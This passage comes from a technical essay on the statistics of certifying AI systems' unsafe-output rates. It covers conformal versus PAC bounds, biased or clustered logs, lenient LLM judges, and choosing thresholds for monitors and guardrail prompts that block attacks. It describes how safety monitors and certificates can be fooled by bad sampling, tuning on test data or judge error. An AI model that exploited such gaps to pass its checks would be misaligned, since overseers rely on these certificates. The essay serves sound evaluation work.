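Both figures come from the beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is (k+1)/(n+1) for k failures in n episodes, which is 5% here, and its 95th percentile is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Conformal risk control compares the mean with the target, while a PAC certificate uses the 95th percentile. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive a similar relation for graded losses. They sort the observed losses, add one more equal to the maximum possible loss B, and give the n+1 losses random weights that sum to 1. The mean of the weighted sum reproduces conformal risk control, and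 its 95th percentile gives a high-probability bound.

The next table uses a 5% target and yes-or-no losses. The third column assumes that the developer sets a threshold on continuous scores that leaves exactly the permitted number of failures.

| Episodes in the log | Failures that conformal risk control allows | Chance that the true rate is above 5% | Clopper–Pearson bound for that many failures | Failures that a 95% PAC certificate allows |
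|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 44% | 9.0% | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 48% | 6.2% | 38 |
| 9,999 | 499 | 49% | 5.4% | 463 |

With a longer log, the true rate exceeds the target by less, but about as often. Even with 9,999 episodes, it is above the target about half the time, though seldom by much.

An experiment by Snell and Griffiths shows the same pattern. They used photographs labelled with the objects in them and tried to limit the share of objects that a model missed. Over 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76% of splits and listed 2.93 objects per image on average. Risk-controlling prediction sets, a PAC method that chooses a setting using an upper confidence bound on the expected loss, never exceeded the target with Hoeffding's bound, but listed 3.57 objects per image. Snell and Griffiths' own method, which takes the 95th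 percentile of the weighted sum, exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits and listed 3.04. So most of the extra objects listed in this test probably came from Hoeffding's loose bound and not from asking for a PAC guarantee.

For the assistant with 5 unsafe episodes in 1,000, the conformal figure is 6/1,001, or 0.60%, and the certificate is 1.05%. The assistant would therefore meet a 1% target under the conformal figure but not under the certificate.

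It matters even more when the only choice is whether to release a system. Suppose an assistant has a true unsafe rate of 6%, the target is 5%, and the developer releases it if a log of 99 episodes contains at most four failures. The assistant passes this test on about 28% of logs. Anyone who uses the released assistant faces a rate of 6%, but the expected loss is only 1.7%, well within the target, because the loss counts as zero whenever the developer withholds the assistant.

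The marginal guarantee can suit a company that calibrates thousands of separate deployments, each with its own log, and cares mainly about the average over all of them. But a regulator deciding on one system has only one log, and needs to know how likely that log is to be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) likewise suggests that a high-probability guarantee over the calibration data may be more relevant in practice. There is also little reason to start from conformal prediction when measuring the error rate of a finished system. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which compares the approaches for predicting the states that a physical system can reach, finds that testing on held-out data bounds the true error rate directly, while getting PAC bounds from conformal prediction involves a significant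 trade-off between coverage, sample size and the size of the predicted set.

### The quantile of yes-or-no labels

If the conformal scores are the unsafe labels themselves, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, then the threshold is the k-th smallest label, which is also 0 or 1. This threshold bounds the next episode's label, and a common mistake is to read it as a failure rate.

For the log with 5 unsafe episodes in 1,000, the threshold at α = 5% is the 951st smallest label, which is 0. The method therefore predicts that the next episode will be safe, and this prediction holds with probability at least 95%. The guarantee is correct but weak. At α = 0.5%, the threshold is the 996th smallest label, which is 1, so the method predicts only that the next label will be at most 1, which is true of every label.

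A developer could look for the smallest α at which the threshold is still 0. That gives 0.60%, the conformal figure from above, but it isn't a 95% bound on R. If the true rate is 0.8%, a figure computed this way is too low in about 45% of logs.

Zhang and Kang seem to have run into this problem in their workshop paper on certifying AI agents. They first ask for a bound on the unsafe rate that holds with probability at least 1−δ. For their conformal certificate, however, they take the 95% quantile of the calibration labels, and their stated guarantee is about the next episode's label. They tested a coding agent on 1,200 programming problems, labelled every output 0 or 1, and held out 200 of them for calibration. They report that 14.2% of outputs were unsafe and that the conformal certificate was 15.4%, the lowest of the bounds they compared.

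The paper's formula cannot produce 15.4% from these labels. It returns the smallest number t such that at least 95% of the calibration labels are at most t. When about 86% of the labels are 0, it returns 1, a certificate of 100%. It would return 0 if at most ten of the 200 calibration outputs were unsafe, but at this unsafe rate we would expect about 28. Averaging over the paper's 20 trials doesn't explain the figure either, since the average of 20 zeros and ones is a multiple of 5%. The same objection applies to the paper's web-browsing experiment, which reports a conformal certificate of 10.1% when 8.9% of outputs were unsafe.

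The formula also makes a smaller error by leaving out the n+1 correction. With 200 continuous scores, it would take the 190th smallest instead of the 191st, and the coverage would be 94.5% instead of at least 95%.

The 15.4% must therefore come from some other calculation, and it is doubtful as a 95% bound on the rate. Clopper and Pearson's rule gives 15.9% for 170 unsafe outputs in 1,200. If the true rate is near 14%, adding 1.2 percentage points to the observed fraction would give a correct bound for only about 88% of logs of that size. The figures for the other methods don't match their formulas either. With n = 1,200, the paper's versions of Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound both give about 18.1%, but the paper reports 17.1% and 15.7%. Its conclusion that conformal certificates are up to 50% tighter than classical ones therefore has little support.

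### An improvement to conformal risk control

Conformal risk control often keeps the expected loss below the permitted level, α. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) presents a method called recertification that uses this slack. On any given log, recertification never picks a stricter setting than conformal risk control does, and it often picks a less strict one, while still keeping the expected loss at or below α.

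The method builds on e-values, which are nonnegative statistics with an expected value of at most 1, such as the betting auditor's wealth. Under the e-closure principle, every valid procedure has a collection of e-values that can certify it, for example the procedure's own losses divided by their permitted level. If an e-value's expected value is below 1, the procedure has left part of its budget unused, and the statistician can add the shortfall back and check which further settings this certifies.

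For conformal risk control, the developer starts by adding a possible next episode to the log. The developer holds out each of the n+1 episodes in turn, applies the rule to the other n, and adds up the losses of the held-out episodes. Bai and Ramdas prove that a rule that ignores the order of the log is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when this total never exceeds (n+1)α. If the total is below (n+1)α, the developer divides the difference equally among the n+1 episodes, then relaxes the setting until the loss on some possible next episode has risen by that episode's share.

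One example has a log of two episodes, a target of 0.5 and a setting λ between 0 and 1. Severe episodes have a loss of 1−λ and mild ones half of that. If both logged episodes are mild, conformal risk control sets λ to 0.5. A known refinement sets λ to 0.25 because it assumes a loss of 1−λ for the unseen episode, the most possible at that setting, instead of 1. If the next episode is severe, holding out each of the three episodes in turn and setting λ from the other two gives losses of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.30. These total 1.35, and the target allows 1.5. Dividing the remaining 0.15 equally lets each loss rise by 0.05, so the severe loss can rise from 0.75 to 0.80, which lowers λ to 0.20. Repeating the calculation brings λ down towards 0.125.

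Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92. This took 500 rounds of recertification and about 138 milliseconds per image. Across their settings, a single round achieved 10% to 26% of the full gain. The developer also has to know the loss for every possible next outcome, which is easier for 100 image classes than for free text.

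The improved guarantee is still an average over logs, so it doesn't bring the method any closer to a PAC certificate. It also doesn't help a developer decide whether to release an assistant after 99 episodes, if the decision depends only on the number of unsafe labels. If the rule allowed release after five failures, it would exceed the loss limit on a set of 100 episodes containing six unsafe ones. Holding out each of those six in turn would leave five failures in the log and lead to release, for a total loss of 6 when the limit is 5. A randomized rule could sometimes allow release after five or more failures. With k failures in the log, where k is at least five, the developer could release the assistant with probability 5/(k+1) and still keep the expected loss at or below 5%. After ten failures in 99 episodes, the probability of release would be 45%.

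## What must be true of the logs and their labels?

The bounds in the last two sections assume that the log is a fair sample and that its labels are correct. The formulas still return a number when either assumption is false, so the auditor has to check the assumptions separately from computing the bound.

### Episodes from the right population

A certificate covers only the population from which the developer drew the episodes. Many safety tests use prompts that researchers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, which differ from what users normally type. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two collections of such prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries, on a score based on word frequencies.

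A model that answers all 520 AdvBench prompts safely gets an upper bound of 0.57% on its unsafe-output rate. At best, this bound applies to new prompts of the same kind. It doesn't limit the unsafe rate in ordinary use, because the failures could all come from requests that AdvBench hardly covers. Kaur adds that the real queries represent only ordinary use, so a collection far from them could still be close to what attackers send.

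The mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an automated grader found 92% of a new model's responses compliant in a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to elicit bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 8% failure rate therefore can't be compared with a target for all traffic.

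### Nothing removed or picked out

Reviewers often read only the conversations that a monitor flagged or a user reported. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, a monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 200 as unsafe. The 20% rate among flagged conversations is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole pool. At least 0.2% of the pool is unsafe, but the review gives no useful upper limit because nobody knows how many unsafe conversations the monitor missed.

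The company can fix this by having reviewers also read a random sample of the conversations the monitor passed. If they read 1,000 of those and find nothing unsafe, the unsafe rate among passed conversations is at most 0.30% with 95% confidence. Since passed conversations make up 99% of the pool, the unsafe share of the whole pool is at most 0.2% + 0.99 × 0.30%, or 0.50%.

Missing records cause a similar problem. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs crash before the agent writes its log, and that the surviving runs give the 1.05% bound of the running example. Crashes may well be more common when a run is going wrong. If the auditor can't recover the missing runs, the cautious choice is to count them all as unsafe, which raises the bound to 0.98 × 1.05% + 2%, or about 3.0%.

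### Data that nobody has tuned on

The developer must not have used the log to build or adjust the system. Suppose the developer of the example assistant reads its five unsafe episodes, adds a filter that blocks those five prompts, and replays all 1,000 episodes. The replay has no failures, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.30%. But if users rarely send the same prompt twice, the filter has hardly changed the unsafe rate on new prompts. The developer needs new episodes to measure the filtered assistant's unsafe rate.

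Keeping the best-looking of several versions also counts as tuning, and it makes a false certificate more likely. If ten versions each have a true unsafe rate of 1% and fail independently, the chance that at least one of them produces no unsafe output in 300 test episodes is about 39%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about choosing a judge, the model that labels outputs in place of a person. The developer should choose the judge on separate data or correct δ for the number of judges tried.

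### A unit fixed in advance

As the first section explained, the rate depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI, for example, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. A developer who chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the lower rate.

Even a published count can leave it unclear whether the unit is a prompt or a response. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. With prompts as the unit, the two-sided 95% interval for the harmful rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If a case means a prompt with at least one harmful response, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The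 rate per response is arguably more relevant, because users receive responses.

When people attack a system on purpose, Kaur recommends counting whole campaigns rather than individual prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has made one independent attempt. To make a second, the expert or a colleague has to start over without using what the first attempt revealed.

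### One thousand messages from 50 conversations

Messages in the same conversation share a user, a topic and earlier text, so unsafe messages tend to cluster in the same conversations. Suppose a log contains 1,000 messages from 50 conversations of 20 messages each, and reviewers find none of them unsafe. An auditor who treats the messages as independent gets a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, but one who counts each conversation as a single observation has only 50 observations and gets a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

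The 5.8% bound holds if the conversations are independent, however strongly the messages within each one depend on each other. It limits the probability that a new conversation contains at least one unsafe message. It also limits the rate per message when all conversations have the same length, because the share of unsafe messages then can't exceed the share of conversations that contain one.

Survey statisticians have a compromise called the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same writer. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average, and for clusters of equal size m it is

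1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two labels in the same cluster. The correlation is 0 if messages fail independently and 1 if every conversation is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. Putting 149 into the formula for a clean log gives a bound of 2.0% per message.

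This is an approximation, because the design effect describes a variance and the bound depends on the probability of a clean log. For this reason, Kaur advises against using Clopper and Pearson's rule with an effective sample size and recommends a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each conversation has its own unsafe rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and its messages fail independently at that rate. With a correlation of 0.3, the model gives a bound of only 1.04%.

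| Method | 95% upper bound | What the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate messages | 0.30% of messages | Independent messages |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.3 | 1.04% of messages | Independent conversations, the right ρ and the right model |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.3 | 1.99% of messages | Independent conversations and the right ρ; approximate even then |
| 50 conversations | 5.8% of conversations | Independent conversations |

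The beta-binomial bound is lower because its model spreads the unsafe messages over more conversations, which makes a clean log less likely. Other patterns have the same correlation. Suppose 5.75% of conversations contain exactly seven unsafe messages each and the rest contain none. The correlation is again about 0.3 and 2.01% of messages are unsafe, yet 5.2% of logs are clean. In this case the beta-binomial bound is half the true rate, and the design-effect bound is slightly too low. With a correlation of exactly 0.3 and a 5% chance of a clean log, the highest possible rate per message is 2.03%, so the cruder design-effect bound is closer to the worst case.

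Finding ρ is a bigger difficulty. A log with no unsafe messages contains no information about whether unsafe messages come in groups. If ρ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the design-effect bound rises from 2.0% to 3.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the scores by multiplying the deviations of scores in the same cluster. This works when there are enough failures, but when every score is zero, the clustered standard error is zero too. The method also needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and puts the real error rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

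An auditor who wants a guarantee should therefore count the largest units within which episodes influence one another, which may be larger than conversations. If the 50 conversations came from ten users with five each, and each user uses the assistant in a characteristic way, the auditor has ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% of users. Shared tools are harder to deal with. If every run in the log used the same search index, the log contains only one draw of that index. As with the server that picks one of two versions, a certificate can still be valid for runs that use this index, but it can't cover runs that use another.

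### When the labels are wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes and disagree. In OpenAI's study, the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A certificate based on human labels bounds the rate at which reviewers like these would mark an episode unsafe. If the reviewers miss one unsafe episode in five and never mark a safe one as unsafe, a 1.05% bound on that rate corresponds to a 1.31% bound on R.

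Human review is also slow, so developers increasingly use a judge. Two numbers describe its mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe episodes that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe episodes that it flags by mistake. If the system's unsafe rate is R, the judge flags a share

TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R)

of all episodes. Setting R to the target α gives the judged target

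α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.

As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, R is below α exactly when the judged rate is below α′.

A developer who ignores this and compares the judged rate with α can overestimate or underestimate the unsafe rate. A judge that flags 2% of safe episodes gives a system that is never unsafe a judged rate of 2%. A lenient judge is more dangerous. If it flags half of the unsafe episodes and no safe ones, a system with an unsafe rate of 1.5% has a judged rate of 0.75% and appears to meet a 1% target. A longer log would make the developer more confident in the wrong rate without correcting it.

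Such leniency is common in some settings. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) found that a language model judge asked once for a verdict approved 38% to 94% of incorrect answers, so its TPR for detecting errors was 6% to 62%. Asking the same judge several times may help little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts by one small judge had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 in four settings. By the design-effect formula, five such verdicts carry as much information as 1.0 to 1.2 independent ones.

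If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can reverse the formula and estimate R as (judged rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In practice the developer has to estimate both error rates from human labels, and these estimates are uncertain too.

### The Noisy but Valid test

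Feng and colleagues built a certification test that takes this uncertainty into account. It uses a small set of episodes with both human and judge labels, and a much larger log with judge labels only. The developer then does the following:

1. Estimate the TPR from the m₁ episodes that people marked unsafe, and the FPR from the m₀ that they marked safe.
2. Compute the judged target α′ from these estimates.
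3. Subtract a safety margin from α′ to get a threshold c.
4. Certify that R is below α if the judge flags less than c of the large log.

With N episodes in the large log and δ = 5%, the threshold is

c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ].

The three terms under the root are the variances from the judged log, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR. Judging more episodes reduces only the first.

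The paper tests the method on simulated labels and on three real datasets. The simulations used 100 human-labelled episodes, 10,000 judged ones and a target of 25%, with 1,000 repetitions. On two datasets of online comments, the task was to certify the error rate of small models that classify toxic or hateful language. On the third dataset, the task was to certify how often the language model Alpaca-7B gives unsafe responses.

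Feng and colleagues report that the test kept the rate of false certificates at or below 5%. With a good judge, it certified acceptable systems more often than a test that used the human labels alone. In simulations where the judge's true positive rate was 0.95, this advantage disappeared once the false positive rate reached 0.5. A version given the judge's true error rates did better than every practical method, so much of the practical methods' shortfall comes from having to estimate those rates.

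The paper describes its control of false certificates as a finite-sample guarantee, but the proof relies on a normal approximation. The theorem bounds the probability of a false certificate by δ plus an error term of order 1/√N + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀, with no stated constant. If the human-labelled set contains five unsafe episodes, 1/√m₁ is 0.45, which is nine times δ. Feng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the approximation may lose precision when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare.

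This can go wrong with the lenient judge from above, which flags half of the unsafe episodes and no safe ones. The system's unsafe rate is 1.5%, and the target is 1%. A set of 200 human-labelled episodes will contain about three unsafe ones. If it contains exactly three, the judge flags all of them with probability 1/8. The estimated TPR is then 1 and the estimated FPR is 0, so the last two variance terms are zero and the judged target is 1%. In a log of 100,000 episodes the judge flags about 0.75%, so the test certifies the system. With three unsafe episodes in the labelled set, the chance of a false certificate is therefore 12.5%, although the developer asked for 5%.

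The theorem is also stated as holding for any given set of human labels. That can't be right, because an unlucky set produces the same mistake repeatedly. In one of the paper's own examples, a hate-speech classifier has a true error rate of 41% and a target of 30%. In a set of 25 human-labeled tweets, the judge wrongly flagged 53% of the classifier's correct answers, which raised the judged target to 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large log, so the test certified the classifier. With the same 25 tweets, almost any other large judged log would have led to the same false certificate. The 5% can therefore only be an average over sets of human labels.

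An auditor can get a real finite-sample guarantee by using Clopper and Pearson's limits instead, which Feng and colleagues suggest for future work. The judged target rises with both the TPR and the FPR, so the auditor computes a lower limit for each and an upper limit for the judged rate, using a third of δ for each of the three limits. If the judge flags three unsafe episodes out of three, the lower limit on the TPR is 26%. With an FPR of zero, the judged target is then 0.26%, so the auditor would not certify the system in the example.

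### A flawless system that usually fails

When the target is low, the judge's false alarms can hide the difference the auditor is trying to measure. Suppose α is 1%, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.02. The judge flags 2.88% of episodes from a system exactly at the target and 2.00% from a system that never fails, so the flag rates of acceptable systems differ by at most 0.88 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer estimates the FPR from 500 safe human-labelled episodes, of which the judge flags ten. The estimate is correct, but the margin for its uncertainty is

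1.645 × 0.99 × √(0.02 × 0.98/500) = 1.02 percentage points,

so the threshold is 2.88% − 1.02%, or 1.86%. This leaves out the uncertainty in the TPR and assumes an unlimited judged log, both of which help the system to pass. The judge still flags 2.00% of the flawless system's episodes, so the test refuses to certify it.

The flawless system can pass only if the judge happens to flag at least 11 of the 500 safe episodes, which pushes the estimated FPR above its true value. This happens about 42% of the time, so the system fails the other 58% of the time, however many judged episodes the developer collects. For the system to pass nine times in ten, the developer would need about 2,000 safe human-labelled episodes.

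Human labels alone would do better. If the 500 episodes are a random sample from the flawless system, all of them are safe, and Clopper and Pearson's rule gives a bound of 0.60%. The developer would need only 299 safe episodes to certify the system at 1%. To use the judge, the developer would also have to measure its TPR on another system, because a flawless one produces no unsafe episodes to test it on.

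Feng and colleagues derive a rule for when a judge is worth using. For large samples, their test beats human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ].

For a system with R = 0.5% and the judge in this example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.2. The judge would help only if its FPR were below about 0.22%. The paper's simulations used a target of 25%, where a 2% FPR matters far less.

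### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two kinds of label without estimating the TPR and FPR separately. The developer takes the judged rate in the large log and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels in the small set. For example, suppose the judge flags 2.4% of the large log. In the small set of 500 human-labelled episodes, the judge flags 12 and people mark two as unsafe. The correction is 10/500, or 2 percentage points, so the estimate of R is 0.4%.

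*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if both sets are random samples from the same population. But with the judge from the last example and R = 0.5%, its standard error is about 0.63 percentage points even with an unlimited judged log, about twice the 0.32 points from the 500 human labels alone. The error is larger because the judge's labels differ from the human labels about four times as often as unsafe episodes occur.

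Later versions add a weight λ that limits how much the judge counts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (judged rate in the large log) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) in the small set.

With λ = 0, this estimator uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, and the best λ never gives a larger variance than human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.18, which makes the estimate from 500 human labels as precise as one from about 600 human labels alone. If the judge's FPR were 0.1% instead of 2%, it would be as precise as one from about 1,900. So PPI can save a lot of human labeling on rare failures, but only with a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the failures.

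In experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI usually certified acceptable systems more often than their own test did, but the PPI tests they used also rely on a normal approximation. An unbiased estimate is not an upper bound, and the usual intervals around it can be unreliable when failures are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose which cases people label, reports severe undercoverage on one dataset and attributes it to rare events and a limited labelling budget.

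The problem also occurs without a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared intervals for yes-or-no labels on samples of 15 to 100 cases. The ordinary t-interval, which relies on a normal approximation, contained the true rate 84% of the time overall and 17% in its worst setting. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, contained it 95% of the time overall and 91% in its worst setting.

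PPI can give a finite-sample guarantee. Both parts of the estimate are averages of bounded quantities, so if λ is fixed beforehand, the auditor can apply a bound such as empirical Bernstein to each part and split δ between them. The resulting interval will be wider than one based on the normal approximation.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) estimates R, TPR and FPR by finding the values that together make all the human and judge labels most probable. It allows TPR and FPR to vary only within 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. This restriction prevents a small set of human labels from producing extreme estimates of the judge's quality.

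On the toxic-comment and Alpaca data, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI and similar methods. A second version groups episodes by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the Alpaca responses, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

These improvements are in a point estimate, and the method provides no upper bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. It reduces variance but introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues find that when the constraint fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains however much data the developer collects. Their theory also doesn't cover using the same human labels both to set the intervals and to fit the model.

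When failures are rare, nearly all of this bias comes from error in the assumed FPR. At R = 1%, a small error in the assumed FPR biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the TPR. Suppose the constraint fixes the FPR at 2.4% when it is really 2.0%, and fixes the TPR correctly at 0.9. With a very large judged log, a system with an unsafe rate of 1.2% then appears to have a rate of 0.75%, and so seems to meet a 1% target.

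The credible intervals are meant to prevent such mistakes by allowing for a range of possible true values. With ten false alarms in 500 safe episodes, the 75% interval for the FPR runs from about 1.5% to 2.9%. Moving the FPR from one end of that interval to the other changes the estimate of R by about 1.6 percentage points, more than the entire target.

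## How can logs set a threshold that keeps failures below a target?

The example assistant had 5 unsafe episodes in 1,000 and missed its 1% target because the upper bound on its unsafe rate was 1.05%. The developer can try to fix this by withholding the outputs that look most dangerous. A monitor gives each output a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system releases the output only if its score is at or below a threshold t, which the developer chooses using the log. Otherwise the system abstains, meaning it discards the output or passes it to a person.

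A target for such a filter can limit either the leak rate, which is the share of all episodes in which the system releases an unsafe output, or the released-output rate, which is the share of released outputs that are unsafe. If the system releases an output in 900 of 1,000 episodes and 3 of those outputs are unsafe, the leak rate is 0.30% and the released-output rate is 0.33%.

The two rates can differ much more when the system withholds a lot. Suppose 2% of outputs are unsafe and a filter withholds half of all outputs at random. The leak rate falls to 1%, but 2% of the outputs that users receive are still unsafe. The leak rate is easier to control because it can never rise as the filter gets stricter, while the released-output rate can. For example, if 10 of 1,000 released outputs are unsafe and a stricter filter withholds 100 of the safe ones, the released-output rate rises from 1.0% to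 1.1%.

### Why the best-looking threshold can mislead

A developer might try every threshold on the log, compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of unsafe released outputs for each, and keep the loosest threshold whose bound is below 1%. Each bound is valid for a threshold chosen beforehand, but the search tends to select thresholds for which the log happens to contain unusually few failures.

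Suppose the risk score is pure noise and the unsafe rate is exactly 1% at every threshold, so any bound below 1% is wrong. Sorting the 1,000 episodes by score puts them in random order, and each threshold releases the episodes up to some point in that order. Trying every threshold is the same as recomputing the bound after every episode, as the impatient auditor did earlier. The chance of a false certificate is again about 12% instead of 5%, and it grows with the length of the log.

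The developer could choose t using one half of the log and compute the bound on the other half. This is valid, but the bound uses only half the data. Two other methods use the whole log for both steps.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for losses that never rise as a setting gets stricter. It was designed for models that output a set of possible answers, such as diagnoses for an MRI scan, where leaving out a stroke is far more harmful than leaving out a normal result. The method also applies to a filter's leak rate. The developer computes an upper bound on the leak rate for each threshold, at confidence level 1 − δ, then picks the loosest threshold where that bound and the bounds at all stricter thresholds are below α.

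This search needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried. Let t* be the threshold at which the true leak rate equals α. Any looser threshold may leak too much, but the developer can pick one only if the bound at t* is below α, and therefore below the true rate there. Because t* is a single fixed threshold, this happens with probability at most δ. The method requires i.i.d. episodes and a setting strict enough to have no loss, such as withholding everything.

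Here is how it might work on the assistant's log. The last column is for the method described next.

| Threshold | Outputs released | Unsafe outputs released | 95% bound on the leak rate | p-value for the released-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 0 | 0.30% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 600 | 1 | 0.47% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 2 | 0.63% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 3 | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | 6.6% |

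With a 1% target for the leak rate, the developer can set the threshold at 0.8 and release 90% of outputs.

### Learn then Test

The argument about t* fails for the released-output rate because that rate can go both up and down as the threshold increases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the rate exceeds α. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold. For yes-or-no labels, the p-value is the probability of seeing no more unsafe outputs than were observed among those released if the true rate were α. A p-value of at most 5% is equivalent to a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of at most α.

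The Bonferroni correction for testing several thresholds divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds and δ = 5%, the developer can certify a threshold only if its p-value is at most 1%. No p-value in the table is that low, so the developer could not certify any threshold.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division by using an order chosen in advance:

1. Before looking at the labels, list the thresholds, starting with the one most likely to meet the target. This is usually a strict one.
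2. Compute the p-value for the first threshold on the list.
3. If it is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one in the same way. If not, stop.
4. Use any certified threshold, such as the one that releases the most outputs.

In the example, this procedure certifies the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and stops at 1.0. Each test can use the full δ because certifying any threshold whose true rate exceeds α requires certifying the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the rate goes up and down along the list. The guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once, so the developer may also choose among them using the same log.

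A poor starting point can end testing before any threshold is certified. If the list had begun with a threshold that released only 200 outputs, the p-value would have been 13% even if none were unsafe, and testing would have stopped at once. At a 1% target, the first threshold has to release at least 299 outputs to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, dividing δ among them. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more useful settings than Bonferroni.

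The same idea works when there is no score to threshold. Many hosted models return only "block" or "allow", so *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* tests whole prompts, with a Bonferroni correction because prompts have no natural order. Testing 20 prompts instead of one only about doubles the number of attacks needed. To be certified at a missed-attack rate below 5%, a prompt tested alone must catch 59 out of 59 attacks, and a prompt tested as one of 20 candidates must catch 117 out of 117.

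A second procedure in the paper writes new prompts based on earlier results. This would normally invalidate the test, so the procedure limits the information the search gets from the certification data. It first computes a bound on separate training data, then checks whether the certification data give a lower one. If they do, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If they don't, it receives a rounded figure, and the check uses up part of the error budget.

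### When an average guarantee is enough

One simpler published rule can fail to provide even a marginal guarantee. It releases as many answers as possible while the number of errors among them, plus one, is at most α times the number released. The added error resembles the correction in conformal risk control. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an example with i.i.d. data in which the rule exceeds its target. This can happen because releasing one more answer may either raise or lower the error rate.

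Their own method starts from a threshold already known to be safe and searches only a limited distance beyond it. Suppose the safe threshold releases half of all answers with a 4% error rate, the target is 10%, and the log has 999 answers. Under the less conservative of their two formulas, the search can then cover at most the next 33 logged answers. This is a small gain, and Wang and colleagues report that the method is conservative when the safe threshold has little margin. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that holds only in the limit of a large log.

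### The abstention floor

No choice of threshold can avoid withholding outputs if the unfiltered failure rate μ is above the target for the released-output rate. Let p be the share of outputs that the system releases. Failures among the released outputs make up at most αp of all outputs. Failures among the withheld ones make up at most 1 − p, which happens when every withheld output is a failure. Together these must account for all the failures, so

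μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the share withheld:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

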